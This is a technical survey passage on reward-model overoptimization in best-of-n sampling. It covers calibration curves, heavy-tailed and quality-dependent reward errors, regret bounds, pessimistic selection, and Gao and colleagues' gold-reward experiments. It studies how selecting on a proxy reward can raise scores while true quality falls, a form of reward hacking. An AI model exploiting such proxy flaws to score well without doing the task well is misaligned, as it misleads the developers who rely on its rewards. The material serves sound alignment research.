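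A reward model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly has a λ of 0.10, while 75% accuracy corresponds to 0.50 and 90% to 0.90. At 75% accuracy, picking the top score should therefore raise the proxy reward twice as much as the gold reward.

To test the prediction, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairings. They then ran best-of-n on 2,733 prompts with n up to 1,280.

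More accurate proxies generally did better, but some pairings of proxy and gold models were outliers from the predicted curve, and pairings with similar accuracy overoptimized to very different degrees. Gold reward hardly fell as n increased when the gold model was trained on unreversed labels, but it clearly declined for nearly all the proxies when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels reversed.

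Wen and colleagues also divided the gold reward gained by selecting with the proxy by the gain from selecting with the gold reward itself. Under the normal model this ratio is √λ, which always rises with accuracy, so its rank correlation with accuracy would be 1 apart from sampling error. They found a correlation of 0.75. They had measured accuracy on responses from various other models, but measuring it on the initial policy's own responses gave a correlation of only 0.64.

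The outliers alone are weak evidence against normal noise. If a reward model is more reliable on some prompts than on others, its overall accuracy doesn't determine the overall ratio, even if the normal model holds for every prompt. The declines are stronger evidence, because with independent normal noise gold reward rises on each prompt and therefore on average over any mixture of prompts. Where it fell, the reward model's errors must have been non-normal or related to gold reward. Wen and colleagues suggest Goodhart effects more complex than the regressional kind. Best-of-n never changed the policy, so those effects cannot have come from policy drift.

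## When picking the top score makes gold reward fall

Gold reward fell in some of Wen and colleagues' best-of-n tests, and independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall. Best-of-n changes only how often each proxy reward occurs, so the fall must come from how gold reward varies with proxy reward among the initial policy's responses.

### The calibration curve

Let the calibration curve Q(u) be the average gold reward of the initial policy's responses at quantile u of the proxy reward. For example, Q(0.99) is the average gold reward of responses that outscore 99% of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. Q and n together determine V(n), the winner's average gold reward.

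The initial policy's responses are spread evenly over the quantiles, and best-of-n multiplies the frequency of those at quantile u by n u^(n−1), so

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

At n = 1, V(n) is the plain average of Q. As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1, and V(n) approaches Q(1). Gui and colleagues show that the identity also holds for an average over many prompts, provided Q(u) is averaged across prompts at the same within-prompt quantile.

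Suppose that gold reward equals u, except that the top 0.1% of scores have a gold reward of 0. These might be the responses that are far too long. The integral then stops at 0.999, which gives

V(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.999^(n+1).

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 0.1% | Winner's gold reward | Gold reward without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
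| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Gold reward peaks at n = 31 and then declines, and from n = 693 onwards best-of-n does worse than picking a response at random. This happens without policy drift, because no weights change and every response comes from the initial policy. The reward model ranks the other 99.9% of responses perfectly.

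### Why the curve has to turn down

An extra candidate matters only if it beats the current winner. It then moves the selection up the calibration curve, past every quantile between the old winner and the new one. It passes a given quantile u if all n existing candidates are below u and the new one is above, which has probability u^n (1 − u). The expected effect of going from n to n + 1 candidates is therefore

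V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in the curve at u. The weights u^n (1 − u) are never negative. If the curve never falls, an extra candidate cannot lower average gold reward, so a decline under best-of-n requires a calibration curve that turns down somewhere.

In the example, adding the 31st candidate raises expected gold reward by 0.00101 through the rising part of the curve and lowers it by 0.00097 through the drop at the top. For the 32nd, the gain is only 0.00095 while the loss is still 0.00097, so expected gold reward starts to fall.

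V(n) may not fall even if Q turns down, because best-of-n averages over Q and can smooth out a small dip in the middle. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) changes direction no more often than Q does, and that for large enough n it moves in the same direction as Q does at the highest scores. They prove that the same limit on changes of direction holds for a finite pool of responses. If a measured best-of-n curve falls, average gold reward must also fall somewhere in the pool when the responses are sorted by score.

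The size of the flawed region determines how large n must be before the flaw matters. If two calibration curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of gold reward. A flaw in the top 0.1% can therefore lower V(10) by at most 1% of that range. A developer who tested the example only up to n = 31 would see gold reward rise at every step. Gui and colleagues show that for any best-of-n curve measured up to some n, another calibration curve fits the measurements almost equally well but has gold reward return to the initial policy's average at a larger n.

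### One peak or several

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that gold reward under best-of-n is either monotone, meaning that it never changes direction, or has exactly one turning point. It allows four cases:

| Name | Gold reward as n grows | Calibration curve that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Keeps rising | Rises throughout |
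| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Keeps falling | Falls throughout |

The 0.1% example is a case of reward hacking. The shape of the calibration curve does not always settle which case applies, because the curve can turn down so early that gold reward never rises. If the curve peaks at u = 0.3 and then falls as steeply as it rose, gold reward declines from n = 1 onward, since even two candidates put most of the weight on the falling part.

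The theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded gold reward, including cases where gold reward changes direction more than once as n grows. Suppose the calibration curve Q(u) equals u up to 0.9, then 0 up to 0.999, then 1. Gold reward peaks at about 0.50 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 43, and then rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000 on its way to 1. The proof uses a result that limits how often an integral can change sign, but that result requires a fixed function inside the integral, and the function in the proof changes with n. Gui and colleagues correctly guarantee at most one turning point only when the calibration curve itself has at most one.

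If gold reward has a single peak, a developer can raise n until it stops improving and know that no larger n would do better, but if the curve has several turning points, a later peak may be higher. Averaging over prompts can create extra turns if the curve turns down early on some prompts and late on others.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a flaw of this kind on real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and scored them with a trained reward model, which served as the proxy. They then set gold reward equal to proxy reward except at the top, where gold reward fell as proxy reward rose. When the flaw affected only the top 5% of responses, gold reward under plain best-of-n began to fall at about n = 50. Soft best-of-n, which does not always pick the top score, gave about 10% more gold reward when they tuned how strongly it favoured high scores. The tuning required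 gold rewards for a sample of responses.

### Independent errors and their tails

The 0.1% flaw was an assumption, but ordinary random error can also make gold reward fall. A response can get an extremely high score because it is very good or because the reward model has badly overrated it. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the initial policy's responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error. A response that scores 6 is either a good one with an error of 5 or a bad one with an error of 6. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is good are p(5)/p(6), where p is the density of the error. The table gives the probability that it is good for three error distributions, each in its standard form with a scale of 1.

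| Proxy reward | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With normal error, each extra unit makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last unit did, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good response. Laplace error decays exponentially on both sides of zero. An extra unit makes an error about 2.7 times rarer however large it already is, so the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. Student t error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows. An error of 20 is hardly rarer than one of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence about the response. For this case, Gui and colleagues calculate that gold reward peaks at n = 11.

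They prove the general result for any gold reward with an upper and a lower limit. What matters is how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls as the error grows:

- If it falls ever more steeply, as with normal error, the average gold reward of extreme scores approaches the highest possible value.
- If the slope settles at a constant, as with Laplace error, it approaches a plateau between the initial policy's average and the highest value.
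- If the slope flattens to zero, as with heavy-tailed error, it returns to the initial policy's average. If any n does better than random choice, there is then a finite n that does best.

With normal or Laplace error, gold reward never declines on the way to its limit, because both densities are log-concave, meaning that their logarithms never curve upwards. If independent error has a log-concave density, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the mix of good and bad responses. For every other error density, the curve falls somewhere for at least one mix.

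*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related theorems that also cover gold rewards with no upper limit. The theorems describe how average gold reward among responses that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. They don't analyse best-of-n directly, but the results apply to it because the winner is a random draw from the policy's responses that score above the runner-up. The runner-up's score acts as the threshold, and it rises as n grows.

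One theorem covers heavy-tailed error that is independent of gold reward. It assumes that extreme gold rewards are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, and that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Under these assumptions, average gold reward above the threshold returns to the initial policy's average as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is only as bad as not optimizing. The other theorem covers independent error whose tail is lighter than any exponential, such as normal error. In that case, if gold reward has no upper limit, its average above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

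The difference comes from how two independent quantities are most likely to add up to a large total. If gold reward and error are both standard normal, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to split into 3 and 3 as into 0 and 6. If both instead have heavy-tailed densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), the split into 0 and 6 is almost three times as likely as the even one. With heavy tails, a very high score usually comes mostly from one large term, and if the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error.

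Kwa and colleagues checked the theorems by simulating best-of-n for n up to 65,536. The standard deviation was 2 for gold reward and, in most cases, 1 for the error, so the reward model was fairly accurate overall. With normally distributed error, gold reward rose over the whole range of n. In five of the six combinations they tried with log-normal or Student t error, gold reward began to decline at an n of around 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, best-of-n never did noticeably better than random choice.

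A more accurate proxy delays this decline but does not prevent it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with gold reward spread evenly over a fixed range, using 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each setting. When the proxy's error followed a Student t distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom and its correlation with gold reward was 0.5, gold reward peaked at n = 12 and had dropped by 0.50 standard deviations at n = 512. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the peak to n = 32 and reduced the drop to 0.30 standard deviations.

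When a heavy tail is lighter, the decline starts at a larger n. In the same simulations, gold reward had not declined by n = 512 when the error had ν = 30 degrees of freedom, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually will. The gain over random choice shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.81 for ν = 30 and 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

Even if a reward model's error is normal for nearly all responses and heavy-tailed for only a few, those few will account for almost all the extreme scores once n is large enough. Making them rarer only raises the n at which this happens.

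### Errors that depend on quality

A serious objection to these theorems is that a reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates confident, polished prose makes larger errors on responses that are polished but wrong. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and suggest that this is why earlier experiments found a decline even though measured scores look light-tailed.

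The identity for V(n) does not assume independence, so it still holds despite the objection. The objection does undermine the reassuring results about light-tailed error, because dependent errors can bend the calibration curve even without a heavy tail.

In the example with good and bad responses, suppose the error is normal and averages zero for both kinds, but its standard deviation is 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. At a score of 2, 67% of responses are good. At 4, 14% are good, and at 6, less than 0.1% are. Good responses score higher on average, but the scores of bad responses vary more, so most of the highest-scoring responses are bad.

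Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded gold reward and normally distributed error. If the error's spread is widest at one level of gold reward, the selected response's gold reward approaches that level as n grows. The gain from selection therefore eventually disappears if the spread is widest for average responses, and best-of-n ends up returning the worst responses if the spread is widest for them.

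In their simulations, gold reward declined by n = 512 in four of the six settings where the error was widest for bad responses. In the worst case, it peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 1.94 standard deviations, to below the level of random choice. In the mildest of the four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Dependence can also help. When the error was widest for the best responses, gold reward was highest at n = 512 in all six settings.

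Kwa and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote. In their example, gold reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when gold reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of gold reward, and the error is light-tailed. They state that average gold reward goes to 0 as the score threshold rises, eliminating all gain, but here it goes to 1. Nearly all responses with very high scores come from the noisy group, and within that group, responses with gold reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.

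The example still shows that an unbiased, light-tailed error can remove most of the benefit. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every response, gold reward would grow without limit. Making the reward model perfectly accurate on the best and worst responses caps this growth. The calibration curve also changes direction twice among above-average scores. Average gold reward is about 0.89 at a score of 1.5, falls to 0.33 at a score of 5, and then rises slowly towards 1.

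Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two other models. In one, gold reward and error are jointly normal with any covariance c. Average gold reward above a high threshold is then roughly proportional to the threshold, with the factor

(Var(gold) + c) / (Var(gold) + Var(error) + 2c).

They assume that gold reward varies more than the error, which makes the factor positive, so gold reward keeps rising. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative. For example, if gold reward has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and c is −1.5, gold reward falls as the score rises. In a jointly normal model, average gold reward is a linear function of the score, so in this case it falls as soon as n increases from 1, and this kind of dependence cannot produce the familiar rise followed by a fall.

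In the other model, the error is heavy-tailed and largest on the worst responses, so gold reward falls to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that, for a given score threshold, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which seems to reverse the usual rule. This reversal disappears when responses are compared by rank, as in best-of-n. If the top 1% of responses by score are far enough into the tail, their average gold reward is about 0.01, whatever the weight of the tail, compared with 1 for all responses.

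*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a "weak" form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a "strong" form, in which it is harmful. Here too, which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

When a response is either correct or incorrect, a rule from Gui and colleagues covers all these cases without assuming anything about the error. The odds that a response with a given score is correct equal the initial policy's overall odds of a correct response times a likelihood ratio, which is the density of that score among correct responses divided by its density among incorrect ones. If incorrect responses have the heavier upper tail, this ratio goes to zero as the score rises, and best-of-n ends up choosing incorrect responses even if correct ones score higher on average.

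### What measured score tails can show

Kwa and colleagues had no gold reward, so they measured the tails of the proxy rewards from two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They reasoned that proxy reward is gold reward plus error, so a heavy-tailed error would normally make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too. Gold reward and error could cancel out, but they consider this unlikely.

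They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes). The Pythia model's scores were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but one outlier left it unclear whether the tails were also heavier than exponential.

A more realistic test used 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from the chat model Llama 2 7B, each beginning with five random tokens. Starling's scores for these were again approximately normal. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail weight, measures how far the highest scores in a sample extend beyond a cutoff. It gave no evidence of a heavy tail, since its estimate did not stabilize as the cutoff varied, which it should do when the tail is heavy.

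Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would generate it with a probability of about 10^−582, so sampling would not find it at any practical n. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise average proxy reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, selection could instead keep only the best response in about 630,000.

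At least for Starling on Llama's responses, these measurements are good evidence against an explanation based on very heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality and common enough to appear in 16,000 samples. They provide little evidence about rarer errors. If one response in 100,000 had an extreme error, a sample of 16,000 would contain no such response 85% of the time.

You also can't tell from the tail of the score distribution how score relates to quality. In the 0.1% example, the scores could follow the same normal distribution as they would if the top 0.1% were the best responses. Any test of the scores alone would then give the same result in both cases, but gold reward at n = 1,000 would be 0.37 in the example and nearly 1 if the top 0.1% were the best.

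Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so the shape of the score distribution can change without affecting which responses are picked. For example, taking the exponential of normally distributed scores makes them log-normal, which is heavy-tailed, but keeps them in the same order. The calibration curve does not change either, because each response keeps its quantile.

Despite these limits, some selection methods rely on score tails because measuring them requires no gold rewards. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts its selection strategy to each prompt using a Hill estimate computed from the candidates' scores. These scores lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate measures how closely the top candidates crowd towards 1. Using only the highest scores gives the least biased estimate, but also a noisy one, because it depends on so few candidates. In Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models,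 a measure of score-tail spread was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. Finding out whether the calibration curve turns down requires measuring the gold reward of the top-scoring responses.

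## Why low average error on the policy's own samples does not protect the winner

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small average error on the initial policy's samples protects best-of-n selection only weakly, and less as n grows, even though best-of-n draws its candidates from the same distribution. Developers rarely have gold rewards for the highest-scoring responses, so it is easier for them to compare proxy and gold rewards on ordinary samples from the initial policy and report the average error.

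### How much selection can amplify the average error

Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given and measure its mean squared error ε² separately for each prompt. This is the average of (proxy reward − gold reward)² over the initial policy's responses, with both rewards on the same scale.

Best-of-n multiplies the frequency of a response at quantile u by n u^(n−1). The winner's expected absolute error is therefore the initial policy's average of the absolute error times n u^(n−1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of the error is ε, and the mean square of n u^(n−1) is

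∫₀¹ n² u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1),

so

winner's expected absolute error ≤ ε × n/√(2n − 1).

The multiplier is 1 at n = 1, 5.7 at n = 64 and 22.4 at n = 1,000, and it is close to √(n/2) for large n. Huang and colleagues use only the fact that the density ratio never exceeds n, which gives the slightly looser limit ε√n. Both limits also apply to the average shortfall, because it cannot exceed the average absolute error.

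In the example with the flawed top 0.1%, let the proxy reward be u itself. The mean squared error is then about 0.001.

| n | Upper limit on the winner's expected error | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 2.24 | 1.00 |

At n = 1,000 the actual error is close to the limit. At n = 10,000 the limit is larger than any possible error, so it is no longer informative.

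The same mean squared error can also be harmless. If every response had an error of 0.032, the winner's error would be 0.032 at every n. The winner's expected error reaches the limit only when the error is proportional to u^(n−1), which puts nearly all of it among the top scores. Someone who knows only the average can't rule out that case, so guaranteeing that the winner's expected error is at most 0.1 requires a mean squared error of at most 0.01 at n = 1, but 0.00002 at n = 1,000.

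### The guarantee for best-of-n

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a comparator, which can be any policy whose quality one would like to match. The regret is the comparator's average gold reward minus that of best-of-n. It depends on the coverage coefficient C, which is the average, over the comparator's responses, of how many times more likely the comparator makes them than the initial policy does. If both rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is at least a constant times C log(R/ε), then, up to constant factors,

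regret ≤ R C log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain responses as good as the comparator's. The second term is the loss from relying on the proxy reward.

The proof uses a sampler that approximates the comparator by choosing from the same n candidates. Best-of-n always picks a response with at least as high a proxy reward as the sampler's pick. Its pick can therefore have a lower gold reward only if the proxy misscores at least one of the two picks, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds both errors.

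Balancing the two terms gives a best n proportional to ε^(−2/3) and a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also show that every selection method has a regret of at least ε√C/4 in some cases, however many samples it draws. This lower bound is proportional to ε, which is much less than ε^(2/3) when the error is small. With a mean squared error of 0.001 and all other factors ignored, the lower bound is about 0.03 and the regret at the best n is about 0.10.

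Best-of-n does better if the comparator makes no response more than C times as likely as the initial policy does, for some fixed C. With a well-chosen n, the regret then falls to roughly ε√C. This covers tasks where responses are simply correct or incorrect. If the initial policy is correct 10% of the time, a comparator that returns a random correct response from that policy makes each correct response exactly 10 times as likely, so C is 10. Even with this limit, the guarantee gets worse if n is too large.

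### A rare response with the highest score

A second theorem shows that the ε√n term is not just a weakness of the proof. For any ε up to 1/4 and any n that is not too small, there is a case in which the regret of best-of-n is at least proportional to ε√n, up to logarithms. The simplest construction that Huang and colleagues give has three possible responses. With a mean squared error of 0.001, it can look like this:

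| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.93 |
| Trap | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |

Best-of-n returns a good response if the candidates include at least one and no trap, which has probability 0.9995^n − 0.8995^n. Average gold reward is 0.10 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.97 at n = 51. It then falls to 0.61 at n = 1,000 and to less than 0.01 at n = 10,000. This happens even though the reward model's average error on the initial policy's responses is small.

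The theorem uses a different case for each n. In the three-response construction, the trap's probability is 1/(2n), just high enough for it to turn up fairly often. The theorem therefore does not imply that any one reward model's regret grows like √n, and the regret could not do so for long because the rewards are bounded. The theorem also does not show that real reward models have such traps. Huang and colleagues describe the tail of the initial policy's distribution as where the reward model is more error-prone, but a small average error allows this without implying it.

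### Amplified error or distribution shift

People who blame selection and people who blame distribution shift can both cite this result, because the limit multiplies an error by an amount of reweighting. The first group can say that selection amplifies an error that is entirely in-distribution, since ε is an average over the initial policy's own responses. The second group can say that this amplification is itself a distribution shift. Chi-squared divergence is a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, and n²/(2n − 1) equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n from the initial policy. At n = 1, the divergence is zero and the error is not amplified.

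Huang and colleagues define the error on the initial policy's samples, but call their coverage coefficients "standard measures of distribution shift". They also write that a smaller n helps "to stay on-support", although best-of-n returns only responses that the initial policy can generate, whatever the value of n.

Whether to call the reweighting a shift is a question of wording, since both sides can agree that best-of-n causes an output shift but no drift. The substantive disagreement is about what would prevent the decline. If drift were necessary for the decline, keeping the policy fixed would prevent it, but the three-response example shows that it does not.

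Which responses developers label also matters. In that example, 1,000 random responses contain no trap 61% of the time, and a test on such a sample would put the mean squared error at about half its true value. But 39% of the winners at n = 1,000 are traps, so developers who labeled just ten winners would find at least one trap 99% of the time. This test requires 10,000 samples with proxy scores, but only ten gold labels. Labeling the outputs of optimization is the usual remedy for drift, and it also works here, even though the policy has not changed.

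### When more data does not help

More training data may not remove a trap that turns up once in 2,000 responses, even if the trap looks like a gap in coverage. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which even unlimited data does not help. The paper is about decisions such as where to resettle refugees, not language models, but in both cases someone fits a model to data and then chooses the option that the model rates highest.

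In the example, the options are numbers t between 0 and 1. For one choice of the example's settings, an option's true value rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. The data are unlimited, noise-free and evenly spread over all options. The fitted model is a straight line through the origin, so it cannot represent the drop. Its mean squared error is only 0.003, but its highest prediction is 0.995 at t = 1, where the true value is 0.

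The same model also produces a decline under best-of-n. With n candidates drawn uniformly at random, the winner's average true value is (1 − 0.99^n)/(0.01(n + 1)), which is 0.50 at n = 1, peaks at 0.88 at n = 14, and falls to 0.10 at n = 1,000. The dataset is unlimited and 1% of it comes from the region where the model fails, so there is no coverage gap. The cause is misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the truth. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless attribute the failure to a shift in the data distribution that optimization causes, so this example also fits both readings.

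A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical to the first, so using it to check the choice would not reveal the problem. Two reward models with the same design and the same kind of training data may likewise both overrate a bad winner. However, a reward model is far more flexible than a straight line, so the example shows only that this kind of failure is possible, not how common it is.

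Their other example uses a model that could represent the truth but is fitted with regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps estimates stable. Nearly all refugees in the data went to location B. A personal characteristic affects employment equally in locations A and B, so no assignment can improve the outcome. Because the data contain so few people in A, the penalty leads the model to attribute half of the characteristic's effect to being in B. The model then predicts a gain from sending people with low values of the characteristic to A. That gain does not appear, so there is a shortfall, but there is no decline because every assignment is equally good. More data would eventually correct this error, but not the error from the misspecified line.

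### Other ways to measure error

Aminian and colleagues give a bound on the regret of best-of-n that does not grow with n. They assume a limit on the reward model's largest error on any response, which is much stronger than a limit on its average error. With such a limit, if no response's error exceeds 0.05, neither does the winner's. But a test on ordinary samples cannot establish this limit, and in both the 0.1% example and the three-response example the largest error is about as big as it can be.

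*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) also changes the measure of quality. It uses the win rate, the probability that a response has a higher gold reward than a random response from the initial policy, with ties counting half. It measures reward model error by the pairwise error, which is essentially the share of random pairs that are ordered differently under the proxy and gold rewards.

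A reward model can have low pairwise error and high squared error, or the reverse. Doubling every score of a perfect reward model can make its squared error large without changing its pairwise error or which response best-of-n picks. Conversely, if most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can put many pairs in the wrong order.

Sriraman and Block prove that, when performance is measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the best guarantee any selection method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. They argue that the disadvantage Huang and colleagues found comes from the assumptions, since rare responses with large reward errors hardly affect win rate.

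How much a trap affects win rate depends on how its gold reward ranks against those of the other responses. Suppose the trap in the three-response example had a gold reward of 0.5. Returning it instead of the good response would halve the gold reward but lower the win rate only from 95% to 90%, because the trap would still beat the ordinary response. With its original gold reward of 0, the trap ties with the ordinary response, so its win rate is 45%.

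Overoptimization can also occur when performance is measured by win rate. Because the density ratio is at most n, proxy and gold reward can disagree about whether the winner is better than a random response up to n times as often as they disagree about which of two random responses is better. In the 0.1% example, the reward model orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but the best-of-1,000 winner beats random responses only 37% of the time under the gold reward.

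### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n, a larger n provides more candidates but also favours the highest scores more strongly. Pessimistic selection separates the two effects. Huang and colleagues aim for the distribution

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β),

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the degree of caution, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The procedure has three steps:

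1. Draw n responses and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Draw n more and go through them in order, accepting each with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), or never if its score is below λ.
3. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one further sample from the initial policy.

Increasing n brings the result closer to the target distribution but does not change the target. The density ratio never exceeds (R − λ)/β, so error can be amplified only up to a fixed limit. Like best-of-n, the target reweights the initial policy using only scores, so it involves no drift.

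The target maximizes the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the initial policy. This penalty is used because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any policy's expected error is at most ε times the square root of 1 plus that divergence. The penalty therefore grows with how badly the reward model could be overrating the policy's responses. A KL penalty protects less well. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the initial policy, compared with at most 11 times under the chi-squared penalty.

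When n is large enough, the regret is at most about ε√C + βC + ε²/β, which does not depend on n. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the resulting bound is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. In the three-response example, this gives β = 0.01. With that β and large n, pessimistic selection returns the good response 99% of the time and the trap less than 1% of the time, while best-of-n almost always returns the trap.

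The guarantee is a lower bound on gold reward, and Huang and colleagues note that gold reward can still fall towards it as n grows. Choosing the best β also requires ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws n responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M by proxy reward. For large n, this limits the density ratio to about M, and the guaranteed win rate does not get worse as n increases. They prove that the chi-squared method can have many times the regret of this rule when win rate is the goal. In the 0.1% example, M = 22 gives an average gold reward of about 0.96 for large n, slightly above best-of-n's peak of 0.94.

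That value of M suits a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores. If the flaw covered the top 5%, the same rule would return almost only flawed responses at large n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever developers do not need a guarantee that holds as n grows.

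## What the gold reward model experiments show about best-of-n

The traps and flawed top scores so far were constructed examples, but Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization with learned reward models. The question of whether it can occur without a distribution shift comes largely from their best-of-n experiments. Gold reward rose and then fell as n grew, even though best-of-n never changes the policy.

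### The experiment and its fitted law

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on example responses written by people, then used them as initial policies. Most tests used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training models to follow instructions.

The proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs of the policy's own responses. The labels contained no random noise, because the response with the higher gold reward was always labelled as better, however small the difference.

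They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and fitted a curve to the average gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero. The fitted law is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. That formula is only an upper bound, but this does not affect the decline, because d is here just another way of writing n.

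In this law, the gain from the first term slows as n grows, but the loss from the second does not. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds 0.53α and subtracts 2.3β, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.38α and again subtracts 2.3β.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gold reward returns to the initial policy's average at twice that distance. The table applies the law to four hypothetical positions of the peak.

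| d at the peak | n at the peak | Gold reward at n = 1,000, as a share of the peak | Gold reward at n = 60,000, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 | 61% | −23% |
| 2.0 | 147 | 95% | 66% |
| 2.5 | 1,407 | 99.9%, still rising | 93% |
| 3.0 | 22,000 | 96%, still rising | 99.7% |

A late peak is therefore very hard to see. If gold reward peaks at n = 22,000 samples per prompt, it drops by only 0.3% by n = 60,000.

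Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. They report that its predictions were accurate, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. But the formula can't hold for every n, because the gold reward it predicts eventually falls without limit, while responses of limited length have a lowest possible gold reward.

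With the amount of training data fixed, β fell as the proxy got larger, and both α and β changed smoothly, roughly following the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

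Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from best-of-n than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly identical.

### The argument, premise by premise

These results suggest a short argument:

1. Every candidate in best-of-n comes from the initial policy.
2. The reward model learned from comparisons between that policy's own responses.
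3. Gold reward still declines as n grows.
4. So a decline does not require a distribution shift.

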